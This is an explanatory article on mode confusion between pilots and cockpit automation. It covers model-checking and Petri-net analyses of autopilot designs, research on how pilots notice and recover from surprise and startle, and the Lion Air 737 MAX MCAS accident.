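Pilots seem to have the most trouble with altitude and speed. Vakil and Hansman describe a search of the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a voluntary scheme that offers some amnesty to people who report problems. Of 184 reports about automation from 1990 to 1994, 62.7% concerned the vertical path or speed. The true share may be lower, because air traffic control radar measures altitude more precisely than horizontal position, which could make pilots more likely to report vertical errors.

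### Three design patterns

*Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation* (Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, 2014) reviews the designs that earlier researchers found to cause such problems and groups them into three patterns.

Some events, such as reaching a speed limit or nearing a selected altitude, make a system change mode without any action by the operator at that moment. Degani's cruise control did this on the exit ramp. Operators often want these indirect mode changes. An autopilot, for example, should level off without needing a new command. But an operator who misses the change may then make a mode error.

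A system can also cancel or ignore a command. For example, the 737's altitude hold button does nothing once the aircraft has captured the glideslope. Andre and Degani describe a household example in which someone watching a film on a video recorder gets a phone call and presses "mute" on a universal remote control. The sound continues because muting is a television command and the remote is still in the mode that controls the recorder. This person hears immediately that the command has failed, but a pilot may keep believing that a command is in force after the autopilot has accepted and then cancelled it.

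Finally, one command can change a second variable that the operator was not thinking about. Degani, Heymann and colleagues (2000), in *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction*, describe an airliner climbing in vertical speed mode towards a selected altitude. If the pilot turns the altitude knob to a value that the aircraft has already passed, the autopilot switches to a mode that keeps climbing at the same rate with no altitude limit, even though the pilot meant only to change the selected altitude. At Perth, the captain caused a similar side effect by setting the minima.

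### Hidden and unseen changes

Any of these changes can be hidden, meaning the operator gets no feedback about it, or unseen, meaning the system displays the change but the operator misses it. Pizziol and colleagues regard a lack of feedback as a structural deficiency and feedback that the operator misses as a potential vulnerability. Paying closer attention to the display can reveal an unseen change but not a hidden one. Even looking directly at the display doesn't ensure a response, since many of the Boeing 747 pilots in the eye-tracking study looked straight at a mode label and did nothing.

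The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six people massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987 while its operators could not tell what state it was in. New Electronics' *Implications for interface design when software and hardware disagree* describes the accidents, drawing on research by the computer scientist Nancy Leveson. The machine had two modes, one of which required a turntable to place a beam flattener in front of the beam. A software error could let the machine fire at full power without the flattener. The beam was then too intense for the dose sensors, which indicated a low dose, and the operators had no other indication of what the machine was doing. One therapist gave a patient several bursts, believing that malfunctions had interrupted all but one of them.

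Some changes are hard to classify because a display can show them, but in a way that few people would notice. On the MD-88 airliner, the only warning of one dangerous combination of modes was a word disappearing from the display.

### An altitude capture that came undone

In a NASA study, twenty-two airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in simulators of the DC-9 and the MD-88. NASA researcher Everett Palmer described several cases in which the aircraft missed its assigned altitude. Rushby (2002) analysed one of them in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*.

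The crew had abandoned a landing and levelled off at 2,100 feet when air traffic control told them to climb to 5,000. The autopilot's pitch mode determines how the aircraft climbs. In airspeed mode, for example, it climbs at whatever rate keeps the airspeed constant. The autopilot also has a capture setting, which limits the climb when armed. The captain selected 5,000 feet, which armed the capture setting, and chose vertical speed mode at about 2,000 feet per minute.

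At 4,000 feet the captain switched to airspeed mode. Three seconds later the aircraft was close enough to 5,000 feet for the autopilot to enter capture mode, another pitch mode, and begin levelling off. Entering capture mode also disarms the capture setting, since capture mode will normally complete the level-off. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. This put the autopilot back into vertical speed mode, but now with no limit on the climb. As the aircraft went through 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," and pressed the altitude hold button. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

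The captain's explanation was wrong. The capture setting had armed, and the autopilot had since disarmed it. The word "ALT" then vanished from the window that lists armed modes, but nobody could have read and understood that in a tenth of a second, so the change was effectively hidden when the captain turned the wheel. The window stayed blank for perhaps 15 seconds while the aircraft climbed the remaining distance to 5,000 feet. The change was visible during that time, but nobody noticed it.

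According to New Electronics, Palmer thought crews in such cases knew the state of the aircraft but not that of the automation. Palmer also pointed out that people in aviation detect and correct almost all errors quickly, as this crew did.

### Searching for the trap before anyone flies

Leveson and Palmer (1997), in *Designing automation to reduce operator errors*, proposed a way to look for design features that tend to cause operator mistakes. An analyst writes a description of the software's externally visible behavior, then searches it for these features. Leveson's list had about 15 of them, including indirect mode changes. Leveson and Palmer searched a description of the MD-88's autopilot by hand and found both the automatic change to capture mode and its confusing interaction with the capture setting.

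Rushby used model checking, an exhaustive search by computer, to look for ways a system's behavior could differ from what a pilot expects. The method needs two state machines, one describing the system and the other describing what a pilot might plausibly believe about it. A state machine is a list of possible states and the events that lead from one to another. A program runs the two machines together through every possible sequence of events and stops if it reaches a state in which the two don't match.

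Rushby described the MD-88's autopilot with two variables. The pitch mode can be vertical speed, airspeed, capture or altitude hold, and the capture setting is either armed or not. The pilot's model has one variable, which is whether the pilot expects the aircraft to stop at the selected altitude. Pressing the capture button switches this expectation on or off, and reaching the altitude switches it off. The pilot's model omits the capture pitch mode, which a pilot could reasonably regard as a detail of how the autopilot levels off.

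In reality, the aircraft will stop at the selected altitude if the capture setting is armed or the autopilot is already in capture mode. The two machines therefore agree as long as

pilot expects a level-off = (capture setting is armed) or (pitch mode is capture)

The three variables have only 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. The program tries each of six events from a starting state. The pilot can select one of three pitch modes or press the capture button, and the aircraft can come near the selected altitude or reach it. The program records each new state that results and tries the six events again from there. The table shows the path the program found to a disagreement.

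| Event | Pitch mode | Capture setting | Will the aircraft level off? | Does the pilot expect it to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | Not armed | No | No |
| Pilot presses the capture button | Vertical speed | Armed | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the selected altitude | Capture | Not armed | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | Not armed | No | Yes |

This is what happened to the captain, and the program found it in 0.24 seconds. When the aircraft nears the selected altitude, the pilot's expectation is still correct, but the autopilot has already changed in a way that makes the next command dangerous. After the pilot gives that command, the autopilot is back in the state it started in, but the pilot's expectation has changed.

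### Repairs that create new surprises

Leveson and Palmer had suggested keeping the capture setting armed until the aircraft reaches its altitude and the autopilot enters altitude hold. The captain could then have changed the rate of climb without losing the altitude limit. But when Rushby made this change to the model, the program found another mismatch. Suppose a pilot climbing to 5,000 feet presses altitude hold at 3,000 and later resumes the climb. The repaired autopilot disarms the capture setting whenever it enters altitude hold, so the aircraft will climb past 5,000 feet while the pilot still expects it to stop there.

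Rushby therefore let the capture setting stay armed during altitude hold, but the program found another problem. If the pilot presses the capture button again during capture mode to cancel the limit, the capture setting switches off but the aircraft still levels off. Rushby made the autopilot ignore the button in capture mode. The program then explored all seven states the system could still reach and found no disagreement.

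This last repair is somewhat suspect, because a button that does nothing in one mode is itself one of the three patterns. The program finds no problem only because Rushby's change also stops the button from altering the pilot's expectation. This amounts to assuming that the pilot knows the button is dead in capture mode, and a pilot who didn't know this could still be surprised.

Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding a rule that could flip the pilot's expectation to the wrong value at any time. The program found many disagreements. Rushby then gave the autopilot a light that shows whether the capture setting is armed, and had the pilot check the light before every command. With the repaired autopilot, the pilot's expectation was correct after every command. This result depends on the pilot checking the light every time.

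None of this shows what would fix the actual aircraft. Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might interfere with other autopilot functions, and Rushby did not know whether the model matched a real MD-88. But the method lets an analyst check a proposed repair in minutes, and here the checks showed that an apparently sensible repair would have created a new trap.

### When a perfect model is not enough

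Rushby compared the system with a belief that a pilot might hold. Degani and Heymann, in *Pilot-Autopilot Interaction*, asked whether a pilot had enough information to predict what the system would do. They started from a task, such as levelling off at a newly assigned altitude. To do it reliably, the pilot needs a model that includes every condition success depends on, and an interface that shows whether those conditions are true. Designers can leave out anything that doesn't affect the task, so an adequate model may be much simpler than the machine.

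One crew reported an incident in which their aircraft was climbing to 27,000 feet and had passed 26,500 when air traffic control told them to descend to 24,000. The autopilot had already entered capture mode. The first officer selected 24,000 feet, but the aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet per minute, too slowly for either pilot to notice. It had reached 28,500 feet by the time the controller asked for their altitude.

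Degani and Heymann explain this with a simpler case. An aircraft climbing to 9,000 feet entered capture mode at 7,000 feet and has now reached 8,500. If the pilot selects 8,000 feet, the aircraft descends and levels off there. If the pilot selects 6,000 feet, it keeps climbing without limit. The outcome depends on whether the new altitude is above or below the one at which capture mode began.

A pilot cannot simply memorise that altitude, because it changes with the rate of climb. According to the formula that Degani and colleagues give, an aircraft in a steady climb enters capture mode when its distance from the selected altitude is

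distance = (rate of climb)² ÷ (2 × acceleration)

where the acceleration is the one that the autopilot uses to level off. Suppose this is a twentieth of the acceleration of gravity. An aircraft climbing at 2,000 feet per minute would then enter capture mode about 345 feet below the selected altitude. At 4,000 feet per minute, it would do so about 1,380 feet below, which is four times as far.

Neither the manuals nor the training covered this rule, so the pilots' model was inadequate. But teaching them the rule would not be enough, because the interface was inadequate as well. The display did not show the altitude at which capture mode would begin, either beforehand or afterwards. A pilot would have had to watch for the mode change and note the altitude at that moment. Degani and Heymann conclude that the manufacturer has to change the display or the autopilot. A well-trained pilot could perhaps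 avoid the problem, for instance by never changing the selected altitude during capture mode, but still couldn't reliably predict what the autopilot would do.

In *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, Byrnes and Sturton (2019) looked for similar problems in cars. They distinguished ambiguities in a system's specification, which could lead two manufacturers to build systems that behave differently, from ambiguities in what the interface shows the driver. They found 23 transitions with ambiguous outcomes and 52 violations of their rules for the interface.

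### Three predicted conflicts and ten pilots

To avoid guessing how pilots misunderstand an autopilot, Pizziol and colleagues assumed that the pilot knows its logic perfectly and can go wrong only by missing a state change. They represented this with a Petri net, a diagram of states and transitions in which tokens mark the current states. One token marks the autopilot's actual state and another marks the state the pilot believes it is in. A transition can happen only if every state that leads into it has a token.

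Suppose the autopilot is in state 1, the pilot knows this, and the pilot can press a button to change it to state 2. If the pilot presses the button, the pilot's token and the autopilot's token both move to state 2. But if the autopilot changes to state 2 by itself and the pilot doesn't notice, only the autopilot's token moves. The transition for the button needs both tokens in state 1, so it can no longer happen. Pizziol and colleagues treat a blocked transition like this as the sign of a conflict. The analyst can look for blocked transitions without listing every way the pilot and the autopilot could disagree.

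They designed an autopilot based on several real ones and analysed it with this method. The analysis predicted three conflicts, and in all of them the system changes mode by itself:

1. **The unwanted climb.** When the aircraft is flying level and comes within 5 knots of its maximum speed, the autopilot makes it climb at 1,000 feet per minute to slow it down.
2. **The disconnection.** When the aircraft exceeds its maximum speed, the autopilot disconnects. The overspeed alarm sounds, and because the cockpit cannot play two alarms at once, the disconnection alarm does not.
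3. **The interrupted descent.** When the aircraft is descending and comes within 5 knots of its maximum speed, the autopilot should again make it climb. But the selected altitude is below the aircraft, and another rule makes the autopilot level off if the vertical speed and the selected altitude don't match. The aircraft therefore flies level.

Each of these changes altered something on the display, although Pizziol and colleagues call them "hidden". In the unwanted climb, for example, the vertical speed turned red. Strictly speaking, a pilot who missed a change had overlooked a visible sign of it.

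Ten general aviation pilots, who mostly fly light aircraft, then flew a 15-minute scenario in a moving simulator. Their flying experience ranged from 55 to 12,000 hours. They were unusually well prepared, because the experimenters had told them to expect abnormal situations, given them a 20-minute tutorial on the autopilot, and required them to recall its logic correctly at least twice. During an hour of practice, they had also experienced the climb near maximum speed, the disconnection, and the level-off caused by mismatched settings, and had explained and recovered from each.

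| Conflict | Pilots who met it | Pilots who noticed | Pilots who solved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted climb | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Disconnection | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Interrupted descent | 9 | 8 | 1 |

The counts come from the paper's tables of individual results. They differ slightly from the abstract, which reports that eight pilots missed the unwanted climb and that every pilot noticed the interrupted descent.

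The unwanted climb came just after take-off, when air traffic control told the pilot to level off because another aircraft was 600 feet above. To succeed, the pilot had to stay at least 500 feet below it, which left a margin of 100 feet, or six seconds of climbing at 1,000 feet per minute. This would have been hard even for an alert pilot, but the tight margin does not explain why seven pilots never noticed the climb. The pilots who failed said they had been busy entering instructions into the autopilot's control panel. One pilot avoided the conflict by slowing down first.

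The disconnection happened at 10,700 feet, shortly before the aircraft was due to level off at 11,000, when a jet stream briefly pushed it over its maximum speed. The pilots were watching the altimeter for the level-off, so they all noticed when the aircraft kept climbing. They only had to press the autopilot button, but half of them took at least 18 seconds to do anything relevant. Responding quickly did not guarantee success, since two of the three who failed had made their first relevant move within ten seconds.

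Nearly all the pilots noticed the interrupted descent, but only one said he understood it. The others thought the autopilot had failed. They had practised both rules that caused the behaviour, but apparently could not work out their combined effect. This is evidence against the assumption that pilots know the logic perfectly. The Petri net correctly predicted a conflict, but the pilots had more trouble understanding the change than noticing it.

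The experiment is a fairly weak test of the method. Pizziol and colleagues counted a prediction as confirmed if a conflict occurred and some pilots failed to solve it. They did not include mode changes that the analysis had classed as safe, so we can't tell from the results whether pilots would have handled those better. Every pilot also met the conflicts in the same order and under different workloads, so it is difficult to say why one conflict was harder than another.

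### What a formal search can miss

Rushby argued that an analyst does not need to know any real pilot's beliefs. A design needs attention if it would surprise a pilot who holds a plausible belief, perhaps one taken from the training material. This is a good argument for using the method to find problems. It is a weaker argument for concluding that a design won't surprise pilots when the search finds nothing, because real pilots may believe something else or be too busy to apply what they know. Rushby suggested simplifying the model in the training material the way Javaux thought pilots do, then checking the simplified model against the system.

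Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, simulate a driver using ACT-R, a computer model of human perception, thought and action. An algorithm then learns a small state machine that approximates the simulated driver's behaviour. Another program treats driving as a game between this modelled driver and the automation, and searches for a strategy that lets the automation keep the car safe whatever the modelled driver does. If no such strategy exists, the designers can refine the model or give the automation more options. So far they have applied the method only to a simplified driving scenario, without the step that corrects the human model after a failure. The method still assumes that ACT-R represents people well enough.

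A search can also cover cases where a person does nothing. *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a system in which the pilot is supposed to agree or disagree when the system classifies a sensor as unreliable. A model checker found a two-step failure in which the pilot doesn't respond and the system keeps using the unreliable sensor, although a reliable one is available.

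Large systems are hard to search because each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the number of possible states. Thirty such variables produce more than a billion combinations, and a quantity such as altitude has far more than two values. Rushby reduced the number of states by recording only whether the aircraft was near its selected altitude or had reached it. An analyst who simplifies this way must judge correctly which details matter. In *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013) combined the exhaustive search with a simulation so each could make up for some of the other's weaknesses.

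Pizziol and colleagues could not guarantee that their analysis would find every conflict, and it did not rank the conflicts it found by how dangerous they were. All three conflicts looked alike in the Petri net. Only the simulator showed that pilots would nearly always notice the disconnection but usually fail to notice a climb towards another aircraft. Even the disconnection may be unacceptable, because aviation rules require the probability of a catastrophic event to be below one in a billion per flight hour. If three pilots in ten cannot solve a conflict, designers have to make sure that it hardly ever arises or that something else prevents the collision.

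## What operators do when the system surprises them

When a system changes mode without the operator seeing it, the operator has to notice the change, work out why it happened, choose an action and check whether it worked. Each step takes time, and the system keeps running in the meantime.

### Noticing

Pilots usually notice that something is wrong from what the aircraft does, not from the mode display. The eye-tracking study of Boeing 747 pilots found that they look at speed and altitude far more often than at mode labels. Pilots can also feel a change in pitch or thrust without having to read a label and work out what it implies.

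Crews who rely on the aircraft's behaviour to detect a mode change detect it late, because the change often does not immediately affect the flight path. The aircraft kept doing what the crew wanted for perhaps 15 seconds in the MD-88 case and 13 seconds in the Perth case. During that time, only the display could have shown them the problem.

Sometimes the aircraft's behaviour hides the fault. Rankin, Woltjer and Field (2016), in *Sensemaking following surprise in the cockpit*, interviewed 20 airline pilots about times when something had surprised them. In one case, a Boeing 737 crew had forgotten to switch on the second autopilot for an approach. If only one is on, it disconnects when a pilot presses the go-around button to abandon the landing. But the autopilot had already trimmed the aircraft nose-up during the approach, so the nose rose much as it would have in an automatic go-around.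 The crew therefore thought the autopilot was flying, although it had disconnected and nobody was flying the aircraft.

In another case, the crew lost time even though the change was obvious. A captain meant to disconnect the autothrottle on an approach but pressed the nearby go-around button instead. The aircraft went to full thrust and raised its nose 30 degrees. By the time the captain had disconnected the autothrottle and autopilot, the aircraft had gained 600 to 700 feet and 30 to 40 knots. The first officer had seen the mistake and said so, but described having to switch mental pictures twice, from an approach to an automatic go-around and then to a manual one.

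### How surprise builds up

Research on drivers gives the clearest numbers for how long people take to respond to something unexpected. Johan Engström and colleagues at the self-driving car company Waymo argue in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* that response time depends on how quickly the evidence contradicts what the driver expected. Older guidance often used a fixed response time, such as 1.25 seconds for a brake light.

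They studied 36 crashes and near-crashes from a large American project that recorded people's everyday driving. In each, an unimpaired driver was watching the road while closing on a vehicle ahead. Two analysts marked the first surprising evidence, such as a brake light on a freeway with no traffic in view. A brake light in front of a red traffic light did not count, because the driver would have expected it. The analysts then marked the point at which the vehicle ahead was growing in the driver's view fast enough to make the danger clear. The time between these two points is the build-up time, and the best-fitting line was

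response time = 0.63 seconds + 0.47 × build-up time

If all the evidence arrives at once, the driver should respond in about 0.6 seconds. If it takes two seconds to build up, the driver should respond about 1.6 seconds after it begins.

The points are scattered around this line, with a correlation of 0.55. Engström and colleagues also tested the formula on the average response times from four simulator studies. In the study with the fastest build-up (0.7 seconds), drivers took 1.04 seconds on average to respond, and the formula predicted 0.94. In the study with the slowest (3.6 seconds), they took 3.16 seconds, and the formula predicted 2.36. The formula explained 62% of the variation between the averages, which is encouraging but is based on only four points.

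The explanation behind the formula is that surprise accumulates until it triggers a response. In a more mathematical version, a computer model trained on driving data predicts where another vehicle will probably go. The surprise at each moment, s, is the logarithmic measure described earlier, applied to the probability that the model gave to the vehicle's actual position. It feeds a quantity A, the strength of the driver's new belief:

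rate of change of A = k × s + λ × A + noise

Here k sets how strongly surprise counts, and the λ term makes old evidence count less over time. The driver acts when A reaches a threshold. A driver with a low threshold responds quickly but sometimes reacts when nothing is wrong, while one with a high threshold may respond too late.

If pilots respond similarly, they should be slow to react to an aircraft that drifts gradually off its path. This would fit the case of the crew who did not notice their aircraft climbing at 300 feet per minute. But the formula cannot predict how slow they would be, because the longest build-up in its data was 2.2 seconds and all the drivers were looking towards the danger. It also does not predict what people do once they respond. Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025) note in *Looking for an out* that most experiments on traffic conflicts have focused on timing,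 although a driver also has to decide how to avoid the collision.

### Startle is different from surprise

A sudden alarm can both startle and surprise an operator. Startle is a fast bodily reflex to an intense stimulus, such as a bang or a flash. Surprise doesn't require an intense stimulus, and can occur even when something fails to happen, such as an aircraft not leveling off.

*Startle Effect Management* (2018), a study by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, reviews how startle affects people. The reflex lasts up to about 1.5 seconds and makes people blink, tense their muscles and stop what they were doing. The interruption can last from a tenth of a second to three seconds for a simple task, and up to ten seconds for a complex movement. The brain also makes a slower assessment of the threat. If it finds a false alarm, the stress fades,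 but if the situation remains unclear, the stress can continue, which narrows attention and makes it harder to hold information in mind.

Pilots use the words "startle" and "surprise" loosely. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* describes a search of American incident reports from 1994 to 2013 that found 902 reports of surprise and 134 of startle. Only 37% of the startle incidents involved an intense stimulus, so many of the others may have been surprise instead.

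Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, tried to separate the effects of startle and surprise. They put 26 professional pilots in a moving simulator of a light twin-engined aircraft. Each pilot flew eight scenarios alone, six of them with an event such as an engine failure, a lightning strike or the main display going black. While flying, the pilots heard a number every 2.5 seconds and had to click a button once if it was odd and twice if it was even. Slow clicks would suggest a pilot had little attention to spare. After each scenario, the pilots rated their startle and surprise on scales from 1 to 5.

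Pilots clicked 49 milliseconds slower for each extra point on the startle scale, after allowing for differences between pilots and between scenarios. Surprise had no significant effect. The effect of startle was small, at only about 0.2 seconds between the bottom and top of the scale.

The result for surprise is weaker than it looks because the analysis adjusted for differences between scenarios, which removed most of the contrast between surprising events and normal flight. That left only a comparison of pilots within each scenario, to see whether those who found the event more surprising were also slower. Most pilots found most of the events very surprising, so there was little difference to detect. The more surprising of the eight scenarios did slow pilots more, but those scenarios also tended to be more startling, and some took more work to fly.

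Other recent results are mixed. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 laboratory experiment in which startle did no harm and slightly improved performance on a demanding task. They suggest that people in a laboratory can compensate for being startled because nothing there threatens them.

### Looking for a new explanation

Rankin and colleagues call a person's current explanation of events a frame. People look for what their frame leads them to expect. When something doesn't fit, they have to reframe, or replace the failed explanation with a new one. The idea comes from the psychologist Gary Klein and others who studied how experts make sense of events outside the laboratory.

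The 20 pilots had an average of almost 10,900 flight hours, and 14 were instructors or examiners. In interviews lasting 50 to 90 minutes, they described 48 cases of surprise. The difficulty they reported most often was too much data or conflicting data.

In one such case, a crew was descending early in the morning after a long flight when a warning indicated that their airspeed sensors disagreed. The pilots compared the airspeed indicators, saw no difference, and decided that the warning was a malfunction. This let them keep their original frame, in which the aircraft was fine. Then a message appeared that the wind shear system had failed, which didn't fit that frame. They couldn't find an explanation for both, and no checklist covered the combination.

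During the descent, the autothrottle increased power and the aircraft began to climb. The captain gave up looking for the cause, disconnected the autopilot and autothrottle, and flew by hand. The captain thought the confusion had lasted three or four minutes. Disconnecting the systems blanked the altitude on the instrument panel, and neither pilot could remember which altitude air traffic control had cleared them to, so they had to ask.

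The crew went through most of the activities that Rankin and colleagues describe. People can question a frame, preserve it by dismissing the odd data, elaborate it with new information, compare several possible frames, or switch to another. Rankin and colleagues added two activities to Klein's original list, both of which matter when time is short. One is switching frames rapidly, as the crew had to after the captain pressed the go-around button. The other is abandoning the search for a frame, as this captain did, and falling back on something the pilot understands, usually flying by hand.

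The interviews are good evidence that pilots do these things, but not evidence of how often or how well they do them. Rankin and colleagues treat the stories as approximate, since people forget details and may want to look competent. All the pilots also survived their surprises, so their accounts cannot show how they differ from crews who did not survive.

### Fixation

An operator who finds a plausible explanation tends to stop looking for others. In another of the interview cases, a warning showed a fuel imbalance between the wings while the captain was in the toilet. The first officer found a difference of 600 kilograms, decided that fuel was leaking and took out the leak checklist, which included steps to rule out other causes. When the captain came back, the first officer presented the problem as a leak, and both became convinced. Following the checklist, they shut down a healthy engine.

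The actual fault was a damaged valve between the two sides of the fuel system. One tank still held as much fuel as before take-off, a strong clue that the crew never noticed. Researchers call it a fixation error when people fail to revise their view of a situation despite evidence against it. A second person doesn't always help. In this case, the captain received the explanation along with the facts. One pilot interviewed by Rankin and colleagues complained that checklists "encourage you to keep moving, not to understand the problem".

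People can also fixate on a small problem and neglect a bigger one. The Eastern Airlines crew near Miami were busy with a light bulb while their aircraft descended into the ground, and both pilots at Perth were looking for a button when the aircraft rolled and dropped its nose. The small problem kept their attention because it was unsolved, though they had not judged it more important than the flight path. They believed the autopilot was taking care of everything else, so they saw no reason to check.

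Stress adds to fixation because, according to NLR's review, it narrows attention to the most noticeable information, which may not be the most important. Operators can also fixate without panicking. One captain told Rankin and colleagues about a long flight on which the pilots had swapped seats and roles. When they hit turbulence, the captain began to think about the cabin crew and their trolleys, and told the first officer to reduce speed. Reducing speed was the captain's own job as the pilot flying, but the captain had forgotten having that role.

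### Choosing an action and checking it

Pilots do not always need an explanation before they act. At the start of a long night flight, one crew's autopilot kept disconnecting after a few seconds. They tried the checklist, looked at the circuit breakers and called the technicians on the ground, but did not find the cause. They turned back and landed because they saw that they should not fly by hand all night with an unexplained fault. The probable cause turned out to be a sensor that made the aircraft's systems behave as though the aircraft were still on the ground.

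The pilots in the interviews disagreed about when to take over from the automation. Some said that confused pilots should fly by hand, because this replaces a system they do not understand with one they do. Others said that it is often better to "sit on your hands" for a moment and let the automation handle a sudden disturbance. Investigators praised the crew of Qantas flight 72 for their manual flying after faults in the aircraft's systems upset its flight, but thought that manual intervention might have contributed to the incident on Air Canada flight 190, which another aircraft's wake had disturbed.

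A pilot who takes over also has incomplete information. The captain who received conflicting airspeed warnings had control of the aircraft but did not know which instruments were reliable.

Pilots can best check an explanation against evidence that does not come from the suspect system. One crew received a glideslope warning although their displays showed them exactly on the path. They could see the runway, so they confirmed that their approach was safe and continued. The autopilot had been using a slightly inaccurate air pressure reported by the airport. The crew could not have made this check in cloud, but the airline allowed this kind of approach only in daylight with good visibility. The Kegworth crew had a vibration gauge that could have shown them they had picked the wrong engine, but the shaking had already stopped, and that seemed to be enough confirmation.

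### Trained responses to untrained situations

Airlines try to shorten this process by training pilots to respond to emergencies from memory. In *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), NASA psychologist Steve Casner and airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested how well such training works by giving 18 Boeing 747 pilots emergencies in a simulator. All of the pilots responded correctly when the emergencies came in the way they knew from training. When similar events came in a different context, pilots took longer to respond and, according to a summary by Rankin and colleagues, had trouble recognising the events and recalling what to do.

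Paries and Somvang (2017) go further in *Human capability to cope with unexpected events*, a review for Sweden's nuclear regulator, writing that the more people train to follow set patterns in anticipated situations, the more an unexpected one may destabilise them. Casner's experiment shows that the pilots had learned to respond to an emergency when it looked like the exercise. It does not show that more training made them easier to destabilise, because it did not compare them with less trained pilots.

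In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017), Landman, Groen and colleagues pointed out that Casner and colleagues had not reported checking whether their pilots were surprised. They designed an experiment to isolate surprise. Twenty airline pilots first practised recovering from stalls in a simulator. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and the essential remedy is to lower the nose. Each pilot then faced the same stall twice. One time, the experimenters had warned them that it would happen when they crossed a landmark. The other time, the pilots believed that the stall exercises were over and that they were now testing illusions of movement. As that stall began, the experimenters asked them to look down at a scale and rate how sick they felt. Half the pilots had the surprise stall first.

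The deception worked, and the pilots rated their surprise at an average of 1.4 for the expected stall and 8.4 for the unexpected one, on a scale from 0 to 10. They also followed the recovery procedure much less closely in the unexpected stall.

| Part of the procedure | Pilots who did it when warned | Pilots who did it when surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the autothrottle first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
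| Start by pushing the nose down, without strong roll or rudder inputs | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Keep the nose down enough to avoid late or repeated stall warnings | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use the trim to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Fourteen of the 20 pilots met fewer of these criteria when surprised, and none met more. When surprised, the pilots also took an average of 4.1 seconds to respond instead of 2.0, though part of the delay must have come from looking down at the scale. Landman and colleagues warn that this distraction probably affected the other flight measurements too.

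These pilots had practised the procedure shortly beforehand, so most had presumably not forgotten it. They did not report significantly more anxiety during the surprise, which suggests that the need to reframe caused much of the trouble. One pilot described having to switch from a different "mental image" of the task. However, all 20 recovered without a dramatic loss of altitude, and many had not followed the whole procedure even when they knew what was coming. More practice might have made them more resistant to surprise.

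In a study by NLR and the airline KLM, forty KLM pilots learned a short technique for handling surprise, in which they regained their composure and looked again at the situation before acting. After the training, they collected information more effectively when unexpected events occurred in a simulator. A classroom session combined with simulator practice worked better than the classroom session alone.

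### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing relied on pilots to respond as trained when it designed the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed within five months. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

Both aircraft had software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing added it so that the MAX would pitch and handle like the previous generation of 737. When the aircraft's nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS lowered it by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. It operated only when the flaps were up and the pilots were flying by hand. It relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, so one false reading could make it push the nose down when the nose wasn't too high.

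A pilot who feels the nose going down will naturally pull back on the control column. On the 737, a switch under the cockpit floor normally stops the electric motor that moves the stabiliser when the pilot moves the column against it. But MCAS needed to work while a pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled the switch whenever MCAS was active. Barshi, Degani and colleagues show in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* that pulling back would stop the stabiliser if the autopilot was wrongly lowering the nose, but not if MCAS was doing it. A pilot who did not know which of them was acting could not predict the result, and the Lion Air crew did not know that MCAS existed.

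### Lion Air flight 610

The surprises began before MCAS activated. As the aircraft lifted off, a false reading from the left sensor set off the captain's stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall. It kept shaking for the whole flight. Seconds later, three more alerts showed that the two altitude readings disagreed, the two airspeed readings disagreed, and there was a pressure difference in the system that gives the controls their feel. None of these alerts identified the faulty sensor. The 737 has separate instruments and computers for each pilot, and when the two sides disagree, the crew have to work out which is wrong.

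Chen and colleagues gave their pilots a milder version of this, in which a bird strike on the same kind of sensor set off a continuous false stall alarm. The pilots rated it the most surprising of the eight scenarios. Their clicks stayed slow for the whole measured period after the bird strike but recovered quickly after the lightning strike.

The captain of flight 610 called for the steps of the unreliable airspeed procedure that pilots are supposed to know by heart, but the first officer did not respond. The captain then asked for the written checklist, which the first officer had trouble finding. The captain also asked the first officer to take the controls, perhaps to be free to investigate. The first officer asked the captain to stand by and suggested raising the flaps, a normal step after take-off. The captain agreed, and neither knew that raising the flaps would let MCAS operate.

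MCAS soon pushed the nose down. The captain ordered the flaps out again and used the thumb switches on the column to trim the nose back up. If the flaps had stayed out, MCAS would not have activated again. But the crew raised them again, and the cockpit voice recorder transcript contains no discussion of raising them.

MCAS then pushed the nose down repeatedly, and each time the captain trimmed it back. After 21 activations the aircraft was still flying safely. But the captain never mentioned the trimming, and Barshi and colleagues suggest that the captain may not have been fully aware of doing it. The trimming worked, but the captain had no explanation for why it was needed, and each correction removed evidence that might have led to one. When the captain handed over the controls, the first officer may not have known that the aircraft needed constant correction. The first officer trimmed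 too little, the nose dropped further with each activation, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

Barshi and colleagues attribute much of the crew's behaviour to fear and stress, which make it harder to reason through a complex problem. This is plausible, given the stick shaker, but they inferred it from what the pilots said and failed to say.

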